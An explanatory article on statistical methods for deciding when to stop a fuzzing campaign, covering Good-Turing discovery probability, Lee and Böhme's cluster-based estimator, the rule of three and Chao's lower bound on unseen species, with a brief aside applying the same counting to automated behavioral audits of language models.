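# Estimating Undiscovered Bugs and Deciding When to Stop a Fuzzing Campaign

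## What a fuzzing campaign is and what "finished" could mean

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer generates a very large number of inputs, runs the target program on each and checks for signs of failure. The word dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used it for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service has taken in more than a thousand open-source projects. A fuzzer can always generate another input, so somebody has to decide when to stop, and a good decision needs some estimate of what the fuzzer has not yet found. The methods for making that estimate come mostly from ecology, where biologists have long estimated how many species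 they missed, and from reliability engineering.

### Inputs, crashes and coverage

A fuzzing campaign is one continuous run of a fuzzer against one target. The fuzzer repeatedly generates an input, runs the program on it and passes the outcome to a bug oracle, which is software that checks whether the run broke a rule. The usual rule is that the program must not crash. Operating systems report crashes without extra tooling, and many memory errors cause one. But if an overflow replaces a pointer with another valid address, the program may run to the end and return a wrong result without the oracle detecting anything. Sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to the program, turn many of these silent errors into crashes, but they also slow the program down. AddressSanitizer slows it by 73% on average. Any estimate of remaining bugs therefore covers only bugs that the oracle can detect.

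Counting bugs is harder than detecting crashes because one faulty line can crash a program on thousands of different inputs. Many fuzzers group crashes by the chain of function calls that was active at the time, assuming that similar chains mean the same bug. Manès and colleagues knew of no direct test of this assumption. They also describe a tool that traced Internet Explorer crashes back to the bad value that caused them. It attributed millions of crash reports to a single bug, which grouping by call chain had split into a large number of groups. Such splitting can inflate the number of bugs that appear to have been seen exactly once, and estimates of undiscovered bugs depend on that number.

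A blackbox fuzzer draws its inputs from the same distribution regardless of earlier results, so it does badly on code that runs only under a narrow condition. Suppose a program does something interesting only if a 32-bit number in the input equals 42. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/2³², so at a thousand inputs a second the average wait is about 50 days. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) also attributes the low coverage of blackbox fuzzers to their lack of information about the program's internal structure.

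A greybox fuzzer gets around this by using some information from inside the program. Small probes record which branches each input executed. The fuzzer keeps every input that reached new code and makes new inputs from it by flipping bits or splicing in part of another input. Some greybox fuzzers also split the four-byte comparison with 42 into four one-byte comparisons. An input with one correct byte then reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and continues the search from there. If every mutation redraws the byte that matters, the search takes four rounds of about 256 tries each instead of 4.3 billion tries. But the input distribution changes during the run, and most of the statistical methods assume that it doesn't.

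The usual measure of progress is code coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that the inputs so far have executed. Bugs are too rare to measure progress by, and a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. But running the code may not expose a bug, since a line that divides by *x* fails only when *x* is zero. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied 878 OSS-Fuzz projects and found that coverage had not changed in 20.5% of the sessions that found a bug.

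Coverage percentages are also hard to interpret because the amount of code a fuzzer can reach is hard to determine. Some code is unreachable under any input, and some is out of reach for a particular fuzzer. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines reachable coverage as the number of code elements in a fuzzer's search space, and notes that computing it exactly and efficiently would solve the software verification problem. A campaign that has covered 70% of all branches might therefore be able to reach all of the remaining 30%, or none of it.

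### The discovery curve

As a fuzzer runs more inputs, the number of distinct finds almost always rises steeply and then flattens. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the greybox fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. AFL found no crashes, but it found 4,944 paths in the first twelve hours, about 150 in the next twelve, and roughly 300 over the remaining six days.

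The shape follows from simple probability. Call whatever the analyst counts as a distinct discovery a species, and suppose that species *i* turns up in any one input with probability $p_i$, the same throughout the run. After *n* independent inputs it is still missing with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of species found is then

$$E[S(n)] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

and the expected gain from one more input is

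$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

Every term in the second sum shrinks as *n* grows, and the terms for common species vanish first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one takes longer.

The same formula explains why a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing is left to find. Suppose a target has 1,000 undiscovered species, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being found per input. Over the next 10,000 inputs, the fuzzer would find 0.01 of them on average, so the curve would almost certainly be as flat as if none were left. Over a billion more inputs, about as many as AFL ran on libjpeg-turbo in its week-long campaign, it would find about 630 on average.

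A greybox fuzzer's coverage curve can also flatten and then jump. On libjpeg-turbo, statement coverage rose slowly from 65.9% at two minutes to 70.5% at ten, then reached 83.3% by fifteen. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling, and an extrapolation made at ten minutes did not predict it. Other plateaus don't end however long the fuzzer runs. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis that traced 61.7% of the obstacles behind coverage plateaus to the design of the fuzz driver, the small program that passes inputs to the target. Rewriting the driver may raise coverage again in such cases.

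How flat the curve looks also depends on the choice of species. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with runnable code, sends 50,000 random strings to Python's HTML parser. The first string executes more than half of the statements that the whole run reaches, so the statement curve is nearly flat from the start. The number of distinct traces, where a trace is the set of statements that one input executes, climbs slowly over the same run.

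Shirai and colleagues found that OSS-Fuzz detected a bug in 36% of projects in the first session after a project joined, 20% in the second, and less than 5% by the 26th. The rate then hovered around a median of 2.19% for thousands of sessions. These later sessions find both old bugs that earlier sessions missed and new bugs, because developers keep changing the code. An earlier study that the paper cites attributed 77% of such bugs to recent changes, but the session counts alone can't separate the old bugs from the new ones.

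A flat curve supports a claim of saturation, meaning that this search method now finds almost nothing new in this target. A different fuzzer, or the same one with a better driver, may still find plenty.

### Five questions

"Are we finished?" can stand for any of these:

1. How likely is the next input to show at least one species not seen before? This is the discovery probability.
2. How likely is the next input to trigger a bug not yet found? This is the residual risk.
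3. How many species remain? The answer is the species richness, the total that the search could find, minus the number already seen.
4. How long will the next find take?
5. Is it worth the cost to go on?

People slide between them easily, and the answers can point in opposite directions. Compare two invented targets.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Species remaining | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of each, per input | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
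| Discovery probability | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Average wait for the next find | 1,000 inputs | about a million inputs |

B has far more species left to discover, but A's discovery probability is a thousand times higher, so which campaign is closer to finished depends on the measure. If A's last species is a harmless branch and one of B's is a memory error, the residual risk is zero for A and one in a billion for B. Neither figure can be calculated from the rest of the table. However, when a campaign has found no bug, Böhme uses the discovery probability as an upper bound on the residual risk.

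The average wait is one divided by the discovery probability, but individual waits vary widely. For target A, about one wait in ten ends within 100 inputs and one in twenty lasts beyond 3,000. The time since the last find, which AFL displays on its screen, is therefore a poor guide to the expected wait. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, it often changed several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude. By Böhme's estimates, the expected wait grew from about a minute and a half at twelve hours to fifteen minutes at twenty-four hours. But the last new path was 18 minutes old at twelve hours and 31 seconds old at twenty-four, so a researcher going by the screen would have thought that discovery was speeding up.

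The decision to continue a campaign can't be made from its data alone. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) discusses a policy of stopping a campaign once its coverage rate, the expected number of new species per input or per unit of time, falls below a threshold. Someone still has to choose that threshold by weighing the cost of machine time against the harm a missed bug would do. In practice, people often skip this step. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recounts a meeting with a company whose blackbox fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

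### Inputs as samples, discoveries as species

Ecologists face the same problem. In one survey of tropical rain forest, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods of 6,144 species from less than half a hectare, and they had no reason to think they had found every species there. Böhme proposed treating software testing as the same kind of sampling. The fuzzer's possible inputs correspond to the forest, each generated input to a sample from it, and the branches, paths or bugs that the input reveals to species. Testers who keep the right counts can then use thirty years of work in biostatistics.

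John Rushby objected in 1992 to extrapolating from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behavior is continuous, he argued, but software can behave perfectly on one input and fail on its neighbour. Böhme answers that the newer statistical tools don't assume continuity. That answer is enough for estimating what share of the fuzzer's future inputs will show something unseen, but not for deciding whether one particular untested input is safe. It also doesn't cover an attacker who crafts an input by hand, because that input isn't drawn from the fuzzer's distribution. Böhme states explicitly that the estimates hold only within the fuzzer's own search space. Ecologists have the same problem with nets, which miss any species smaller than the mesh.

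The counts themselves are simple. Choose a sampling unit, which is whatever counts as one draw: an input here, though an hour of fuzzing would also do. For each species, record how many sampling units showed it. Suppose that six inputs execute the branches *ab*, *a*, *abc*, *ad*, *ab* and *ace*. The tally is:

| Number of inputs, *k* | Species seen in exactly *k* inputs | $f_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*, *e* | 2 |
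| 2 | *c* | 1 |
| 3 | *b* | 1 |
| 6 | *a* | 1 |

An input that runs branch *a* fifty times in a loop adds only one to that branch's count. Species seen in exactly one sampling unit are called singletons, and those seen in exactly two are called doubletons. Their numbers are $f_1$ and $f_2$. The goal is to estimate $f_0$, the number of species not seen in any unit.

Most of the information about $f_0$ comes from the rare species in this table. A branch that every input reaches would have been found however many others remained undiscovered. A branch seen once in a million inputs was nearly missed, and when many species were nearly missed, others probably were missed. The Fuzzing Book simulates wartime codebreakers who recover the three-letter keys of 2,000 messages. They see 1,009 different keys, 802 of them only once, so many keys clearly remain unseen (there are 17,576 in all). On libjpeg-turbo,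 AFL had 447 singletons after twelve hours and 95 after twenty-four, with about 5,100 paths found by then. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's estimator of the discovery probability needs only $f_1$ and the number of inputs, and Anne Chao's estimator of species richness also uses $f_2$ and the number of species seen.

Operators of automated behavioral audits must also decide when to stop. In these audits, one language model, the auditor, converses with another, the target, across many scenarios, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcripts for behavior the developers would not want. The operator writes seed instructions, short texts that tell the auditor which scenario to try, and can always write more. Suppose 500 runs have revealed nine kinds of troubling behavior, and the last 100 runs added none. The target may have no other kinds, or it may have thirty more that this auditor would reveal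 once in ten thousand runs or never. If the operator treats each audit run as a sampling unit and each kind of behavior as a species, they can fill in the same frequency table as a fuzzing team, though it remains to be seen whether the estimates hold for audits.

### A running example

One small data set will do for most of the calculations. A blackbox fuzzer has run 10,000 independent inputs, with these results:

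| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs, *n* | 10,000 |
| Species seen, *S(n)* | 80 |
| Singletons, $f_1$ | 12 |
| Doubletons, $f_2$ | 6 |
| Species seen in three or more inputs | 62 |

Each of the twelve singletons appeared in a different input, so the calculations of the coverage rate and the discovery probability both start from the same number, twelve per 10,000 inputs. But one input can show several species. If one input had produced all twelve singletons, there would still be twelve per 10,000 inputs, but only one input in 10,000 would have contributed any. The coverage rate and the discovery probability would then need separate estimates.

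## Estimating the chance that the next test finds something new

After 10,000 inputs, the blackbox fuzzer in the running example has found 80 species. Its operator wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal an 81st. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the inputs already run, so the operator can decide whether to continue the campaign without first running many more inputs and counting how many reveal something new. Turing needed the method during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each message's key was a three-letter group from a codebook, and he wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had already seen. Good published the method in 1953, with Turing's permission.

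### The Good-Turing estimate

Set aside any one of the 10,000 inputs and ask whether it shows a species that the other 9,999 lack. It does so only if it contains a singleton, since a singleton appeared in one input and no other. Each singleton was new when it appeared, and it would still have been new if its input had come last. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so any of them could equally well have been the last. Averaged over all 10,000 choices, the input set aside shows $f_1/n$ species that the rest lack. This average is the Good-Turing estimate of the coverage rate:

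$$\hat U(n) = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.0012$$

The operator can expect about one new species per 833 inputs, or 0.0012 per input. Each of the twelve singletons lies in a different input, so the estimated probability that the next input finds a new species is also 0.0012.

The algebra confirms the argument. A species with probability $p_i$ ends up as a singleton with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so

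$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The expected gain from the next input has the same form, with $n$ in place of $n-1$ in the exponent. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore for a campaign one input shorter, which makes it slightly too high. The excess is approximately $2f_2/(n(n-1))$, where $f_2$ is the number of doubletons. In the running example, this is 0.00000012, or a ten-thousandth of the estimate.

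Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, carry this correction further, for samples in which each draw shows exactly one species. Repeating the same step of algebra gives the series

$$\frac{f_1}{\binom{n}{1}} - \frac{f_2}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{f_3}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots$$

whose remaining bias after all *n* terms is vanishingly small unless one species dominates the sample. They also searched for formulas with a lower mean squared error than Good-Turing's, and compared them on six distributions with 200 species each. For a fuzzer that runs millions of inputs, the bias is already negligible. Chance variation in $f_1$ matters far more.

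Two simulations in The Fuzzing Book compare the estimate with a direct measurement. In the codebreaking simulation, 802 of the keys were singletons after 2,000 messages, which gives an estimate of 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000. The other simulation used the HTML parser, with traces as species. At a hundred points during the run, the code sent the parser 500 fresh inputs and recorded the share that produced a new trace. The estimate followed these measurements closely and fluctuated less. A batch of 500 inputs is too small to measure a probability much below 1 in 500, whereas the estimate uses every input so far and needs no extra ones.

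Twelve hours into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, there were 447 singletons in 63.6 million inputs, so the Good-Turing estimate was 7 in a million. At twenty-four hours, there were 95 in 124.8 million, and the estimate was 0.76 in a million. Böhme also inverted the median wait for the last eleven finds, but the result still varied by one to three orders of magnitude, while the Good-Turing estimate did not. However, the Good-Turing estimate needs a correction for AFL, because AFL is a greybox fuzzer and its inputs don't come from one fixed distribution.

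### From new code to new bugs

Most operators care about new code because it may contain bugs. Three of the quantities defined so far form a chain:

$$\text{residual risk} \;\le\; \text{discovery probability} \;\le\; \text{coverage rate}$$

The inequality on the right always holds. An input that shows five new species counts once towards the discovery probability and five times towards the coverage rate.

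The inequality on the left holds only if every input that triggers an undiscovered bug also shows a new species. This condition can fail if the only species are branches. For example, if earlier inputs have already run a line that divides by *x*, the first input that sets *x* to zero crashes the program without reaching a new branch. If the fuzzer had already covered every branch it could reach before finding this bug, the discovery probability would be zero even though the bug would keep the residual risk above zero.

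Böhme fixes this by counting bugs as species too. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, a species is the path an input took combined with whether the program crashed. A crash on a familiar path then counts as a discovery, so the chain still holds. As long as nothing has crashed, the frequency table is the same as for paths alone, so the operator gets the same $f_1/n$ with no extra work.

But the chain relates the true quantities, and the operator has only an estimate. Suppose the fuzzer has covered everything it can reach and no singletons remain, but a bug in covered code crashes one input in 10,000. After 10,000 inputs, about 37% of campaigns will have missed the bug. In those campaigns $f_1$ is zero, so the estimate is zero while the residual risk is 0.0001. Another 37% will have hit the bug exactly once. Their estimate is 0.0001, but the residual risk is zero because they have found the bug.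 The errors cancel on average over all campaigns, but an operator who has seen no bug is always in the group whose estimate is too low.

A more direct bound uses only the fact that *n* independent inputs triggered no bug. If each input triggers one with probability *r*, all *n* miss with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, at least 95% of campaigns of this length would have found a bug. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial suffers a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that zero events don't show that a treatment is harmless. For 99% confidence the numerator rises to 4.6.

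If none of the 80 species in the running example is a bug, the rule of three bounds the residual risk at 0.0003. That is a quarter of the Good-Turing figure of 0.0012, and the rule gives the lower number whenever there are more than three singletons. This seems to conflict with *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), which states that the discovery probability is the best possible upper bound when nobody knows which species are bugs. That bound allows for the case in which every unseen species is a bug. But those bugs would have been in the program since the campaign began, and if their combined chance was 0.0012 per input, the probability of 10,000 inputs missing them all would be about six in a million.

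For a blackbox campaign that has found no bugs, the rule of three gives the better bound on residual risk, with an explicit confidence level. But the bound depends only on the number of inputs, so a campaign in which every second input still reaches new code gets the same 0.0003 as one that has found nothing new for days. Operators need the discovery probability to tell whether the search is still finding new behavior. They also need it when running a greybox fuzzer, because reaching new code changes the inputs that follow, which makes a bug-free record weaker evidence about the next input.

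### When one input opens a long stretch of new code

In the running example, no two singletons come from the same input. In real code, a single input tends to cover several elements together, because a statement inside an `if` can run only after the condition has been evaluated, and the first call to a function may run its whole body and everything that the body calls.

Lee and Böhme illustrate the effect with an imaginary program. Most inputs take a path of 20 to 30 basic blocks, where a basic block is a stretch of code with no branch inside it. A rare input takes a different route, about 1,000 blocks long. The hundredth input is the first to do so, and input 190 is the second:

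| Inputs run | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate | Inputs containing a singleton | Their share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 5.39 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

One input multiplies the estimate by about 250. The estimate then declines only slowly, because the new blocks remain singletons until another input runs them. The second visit removes some old singletons but adds more new ones, so the number of singletons rises by about 500.

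Lee and Böhme attribute the problem partly to an assumption in Good-Turing that code elements are independent of one another. Good-Turing doesn't need that assumption to estimate the coverage rate. The inputs must be independent of each other, but the expected number of new elements is the same whether they arrive together or separately. When elements arrive together, the estimate does become erratic, and the coverage rate can't be treated as the discovery probability, because a rate such as ten new blocks per input is possible but exceeds 1.

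The same thing can happen less visibly. If one input had produced all twelve singletons in the running example, Good-Turing would still estimate the discovery probability at 0.0012, but 0.0001 would be a better estimate.

### Counting inputs instead of species

The remedy follows from the argument that produced Good-Turing. Set aside one input at random and ask for the probability that it shows *at least one* species that the others lack. The answer is the share of inputs that contain a singleton:

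$$\hat m(n) = \frac{\text{number of inputs containing at least one singleton}}{n}$$

Ma and Chao (1993), in *Generalized Sample Coverage with an Application to Chinese Poems*, developed this estimator for samples in which one observation can contain several dependent species. In their application, a line of verse corresponds to an input and its characters correspond to species. Several characters that occur nowhere else may appear in the same line, just as one input may reach many new blocks. The estimate can't exceed 1 or the Good-Turing estimate, and it equals the Good-Turing estimate when every singleton comes from a different input. Ma and Chao proved that it converges to the true value as the sample grows.

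Computing it the obvious way takes too much memory. Nobody knows which species will be singletons until the campaign ends, so the fuzzer would have to record which blocks every input ran. The slides for *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* give the example of a program with 14,355 blocks that ran 467,938,080 inputs in a day, for which the full record would need more than six trillion entries.

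Lee and Böhme avoid this by storing the current singletons in clusters, where a cluster is a set of singletons that one input ran together. For each new input, their algorithm does the following:

1. Find the blocks that this input ran and that were singletons until now. Remove them from their clusters, since two inputs have now run them.
2. Find the blocks that no earlier input ran. If there are any, put them together in a new cluster and mark them as seen.
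3. Forget the input.

The number of non-empty clusters equals the number of inputs that contain a singleton, and dividing it by *n* gives the estimate. The paper's pseudocode never deletes emptied clusters, so an implementation has to delete them or leave them out of the count. Memory use now depends on the size of the program instead of the length of the campaign.

The six inputs from the earlier frequency table show the steps, if the last one also runs three new branches, *f*, *g* and *h*:

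| Input | Branches run | Clusters afterwards | Singletons / *n* | Clusters / *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ab* | {*a, b*} | 2/1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | *a* | {*b*} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | *abc* | {*c*} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | *ad* | {*c*}, {*d*} | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 5 | *ab* | {*c*}, {*d*} | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | *acefgh* | {*d*}, {*e, f, g, h*} | 5/6 | 2/6 |

The sixth input empties the cluster holding *c* and creates a cluster of four. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.83, while the cluster estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.33.

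The fuzzer can also ignore many blocks. If the blocks that directly follow block *B* can be reached only through *B*, the fuzzer doesn't need to track *B*. When only one input has run *B*, that input has also run one of the following blocks, and no other input can have run that block. The following block is therefore a singleton in the same input, so tracking *B* adds nothing to the cluster count. On average across eight programs, this rule and the corresponding rule for blocks that precede *B* removed 43% of blocks, and the programs then ran inputs 1.83 times as fast.

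### Tests on eight programs

Lee and Böhme tested both estimators on eight programs from FuzzBench, a benchmark suite for fuzzers. The programs range in size from the compression library Zlib, with about 1,800 basic blocks, to the XML parser Libxml2, with about 94,000. They turned the greybox fuzzer AFL++ into a blackbox fuzzer by making it ignore what it found, and repeated each 24-hour campaign 20 times.

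To obtain the true discovery probability at any moment, they looked ahead. If the fuzzer had run *n* inputs, they took the next *n* and counted how many reached code that was still uncovered at that moment. Checking the estimate at 24 hours therefore required 48 hours of fuzzing. Since both estimates and the measured value have the same denominator, the counts can be compared directly. These come from a single run each on Freetype2, a font library, and Libpng, an image library:

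| Time | Freetype2: singletons | Clusters | Later inputs with new code | Libpng: singletons | Clusters | Later inputs with new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 | 59 | 44 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 | 31 | 26 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

On Freetype2, the cluster count stayed within five of the measured value throughout. The number of singletons more than doubled between the first hour and the last, although the number of inputs that found new code hardly changed. At 24 hours, the Good-Turing estimate was about seven times too high. On Libpng, the two estimators gave nearly the same results. Lee and Böhme attribute this to the program's small size and short execution paths, which mean that few new blocks are found together.

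The cluster estimator had a lower error than Good-Turing on all eight programs in the suite, and its median absolute error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. On the database engine Sqlite3, Good-Turing's average error was 8.5 times the true value and the cluster estimator's was 0.14 times. On Libpng, the average errors were 1.62 and 1.10 times the true value.

These errors affect when a campaign ends. Suppose an operator stops once the discovery probability falls to a chosen threshold. The times below are in minutes, averaged over the 20 runs:

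| Program | Threshold | Truly reached | By clusters | By Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 355.9 |
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 10,000 | 328.5 | 348.2 | not within 24 hours |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 354.6 |
| Libpng | 1 in 10 million | 291.7 | 539.3 | 565.1 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 567.2 | 780.7 |

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, an operator using Good-Turing would have fuzzed Sqlite3 for almost six hours when six and a half minutes were enough. Excluding Libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, the median error in stopping time was 17% with clusters and 127% with Good-Turing.

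Both estimators failed badly on Libpcap. Lee and Böhme explain that blackbox fuzzing finds very little new code in this program, and that such a low discovery probability is hard to estimate. Their procedure also made success impossible, because when no singletons are left, they set the count to 1 to keep the estimate above zero, so neither estimate can fall below $1/n$. An estimate of 1 in 100 million therefore requires at least 100 million inputs, which take roughly five hours at Libpcap's speed of about 5,400 inputs a second.

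The "true" time of 1.6 minutes is also doubtful. The fuzzer had run about half a million inputs by then, so the discovery probability was measured over the next half a million. A single discovery among those would have put the measured probability near 2 in a million, so it could only be at or below the threshold if they found nothing. But finding nothing in half a million inputs isn't enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 million from 1 in a million. The Libpcap result is therefore weak evidence against either estimator. It does show that a campaign can't establish a discovery probability much smaller than one divided by the number of inputs it has run.

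In a separate experiment, Lee and Böhme compared the estimates with the true residual risk. They chose four programs in which blackbox fuzzing finds bugs within a day, and ran each campaign five times. Both estimators were far too high, as expected from the chain, because most new code contains no bug. Good-Turing's average error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the true risk, and the cluster estimator's from 38 to 348 times. Lee and Böhme describe this as an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the program. Counting clusters removes most of the gap between coverage rate and discovery probability, but doesn't correct for new code that contains no new bugs.

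### Noise, and a practitioner's doubts

In the blog post *Good-Turing Fuzzing* (2018), written soon after Böhme's proposal, a practitioner doubts that anyone can rely on the estimate mechanically to stop a fuzzer. He or she asks what threshold to use, which is a question of policy, and argues that the formula requires the number of unseen paths, which nobody knows, and that the resulting probabilities are too small to be useful.

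That argument uses the chance of hitting one particular unseen path instead of the chance of hitting any of them. The post assumes 1,000 singletons after 20,000 inputs and 4.3 billion possible paths, the number of values that AFL's 32-bit path identifier can take. Dividing 1,000 by both 20,000 and 4.3 billion gives the chance for one particular path, about 1 in 86 billion. At a thousand inputs a second, that would put the next find nearly three years away. The chance of hitting any unseen path is 4.3 billion times larger, which is 1,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.05. The next find should therefore take about 20 inputs, however many paths remain unseen.

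The post's remaining objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the number of singletons fluctuates, so the estimate may fall below the threshold and later rise above it. Böhme cites Robbins's proof that the mean squared error of Good-Turing is less than $1/n$, and takes this as a sign of accuracy for large *n*. But this bound is too loose to help with rare discoveries. With 10,000 inputs, it allows a typical error of up to 0.01, which is eight times the estimate in the running example.

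A sharper approximation is available when singletons mostly arrive separately. The standard error is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n},$$

which is 0.0005 in the running example. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0002 and 0.0022. With only three singletons and two doubletons left, the standard error would be almost as large as the estimate itself, and bunching makes it larger still.

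*An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) raises the same concern about k-means++, a method for sorting data into groups that users restart from random starting points in the hope of a better result. The paper warns that a rule based only on Good-Turing could end the restarts too early, because the estimate varies so much in small samples. Fuzzing campaigns run far more inputs, but near the end they may have just as few singletons. In the Libpng run, nine clusters remained after six hours, and only one of the next *n* inputs reached new code. An operator who checks the estimate continuously and stops the first time it falls below the threshold will tend to stop when the estimate is low partly by chance.

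## Estimating how many species remain undiscovered

The operator in the running example estimates that the next input has a 0.0012 chance of showing a new species, but can't work out from this how many species are left. A million more species that each appear in one input in a trillion would raise that chance by only 0.000001. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the operator would see the same frequency table with or without them.

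A formula that uses only the frequency table cannot rule out such species. According to Liyanage and colleagues, Anne Chao concluded in 1984 that a point estimate of species richness was unreasonable and proposed a lower bound instead.

### Chao's lower bound

The bound follows from comparing the expected numbers of unseen species, singletons and doubletons. Let $w_i = (1-p_i)^n$ be the probability that species *i* is still unseen after *n* inputs, and let $r_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$ be its odds of appearing in one input. Then

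$$E[f_0] = \sum_i w_i, \qquad E[f_1] = n\sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad E[f_2] = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2.$$

Dividing the second and third expressions by the first turns the sums into averages of $r_i$ and $r_i^2$, in which each species has the weight $w_i$. The average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

$$\frac{2E[f_2]}{n(n-1)\,E[f_0]} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{E[f_1]}{n\,E[f_0]}\right)^2.$$

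Solving for the number of unseen species gives

$$E[f_0] \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2E[f_2]}.$$

The operator puts the observed $f_1$ and $f_2$ in place of the expected values. With 12 singletons and 6 doubletons, the bound is 144/12 = 12 unseen species. The program therefore has at least 92 species, and the campaign has found at most 87% of them. The factor $(n-1)/n$ is 0.9999 here, but with only ten sampling units it would lower the bound by a tenth. Ecologists call the estimator Chao1 when each draw yields exactly one species, and Chao2 for incidence data, in which a sampling unit can contain several.

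The two sides are equal only if all species have the same probability. Böhme notes that in practice the bound works as an unbiased estimate as long as the unseen species and the singletons are about equally rare. Software seldom meets that condition, since one branch may require the fuzzer to guess a single byte and another may require four.

The inequality also holds only for expected values, and the observed counts are small. If one of the twelve singletons had turned up a second time, there would be 11 singletons and 7 doubletons, and the bound would fall from 12 to 8.6. Treating the two counts as independent Poisson variables gives the bound a standard error of about 8.5. When there are no doubletons, the formula would divide by zero, so Chao uses $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ instead, which gives a bound of 66 unseen species for twelve singletons. A bias-corrected version, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$,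 works with or without doubletons and gives 9.4 in the running example.

On libjpeg-turbo, the estimate changed much more than this. After twelve hours, AFL had 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, which gives an estimate of 1,427 unseen paths. After twenty-four hours, it had 95 singletons and 42 doubletons, which gives an estimate of 107. The second estimate was too low, since AFL found roughly 300 more paths in the next six days. The first was probably far too high, since AFL found only 448 more paths between the twelfth hour and the end of the week, when the same formula estimated that 16 remained unseen.

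### The jackknife and the coverage-based estimators

The jackknife starts from the observation that the number of species found so far is too low, and assumes that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Doubling the campaign would then halve the number of unseen species. Under this assumption, $E[S(n)] = S - a/n$ for some constant *a*, and a campaign one input shorter would find $S - a/(n-1)$ on average. Combining the two removes *a*:

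$$S = n\,E[S(n)] - (n-1)\,E[S(n-1)].$$

The operator can estimate the shorter campaign's result by leaving out each input in turn. Doing so loses $f_1/n$ species on average, because only singletons disappear. Substituting this gives the first-order jackknife:

$$\hat S_{J1} = S(n) + \frac{n-1}{n}f_1 \approx S(n) + f_1.$$

The second-order jackknife also allows a $1/n^2$ term in the shortfall, and is approximately $S(n) + 2f_1 - f_2$. In the running example, the first-order jackknife gives 92 species and the second-order gives 98. The first-order estimate matches Chao's bound only because the example has exactly twice as many singletons as doubletons. The first-order jackknife can never estimate more unseen species than there are singletons, so it can at most double the count, even if every species seen so far is a singleton.

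Coverage-based estimators take a different route. They are called ACE for abundance data, where each draw shows one species, and ICE for incidence data. Both treat species seen more than about ten times as fully discovered and concentrate on the rest. For these rare species, they estimate the sample coverage $\hat C$, which is one minus the number of singletons divided by the total number of sightings of rare species. The estimate is then

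$$\hat S = S_{\text{frequent}} + \frac{S_{\text{rare}}}{\hat C} + \frac{f_1}{\hat C}\hat\gamma^2,$$

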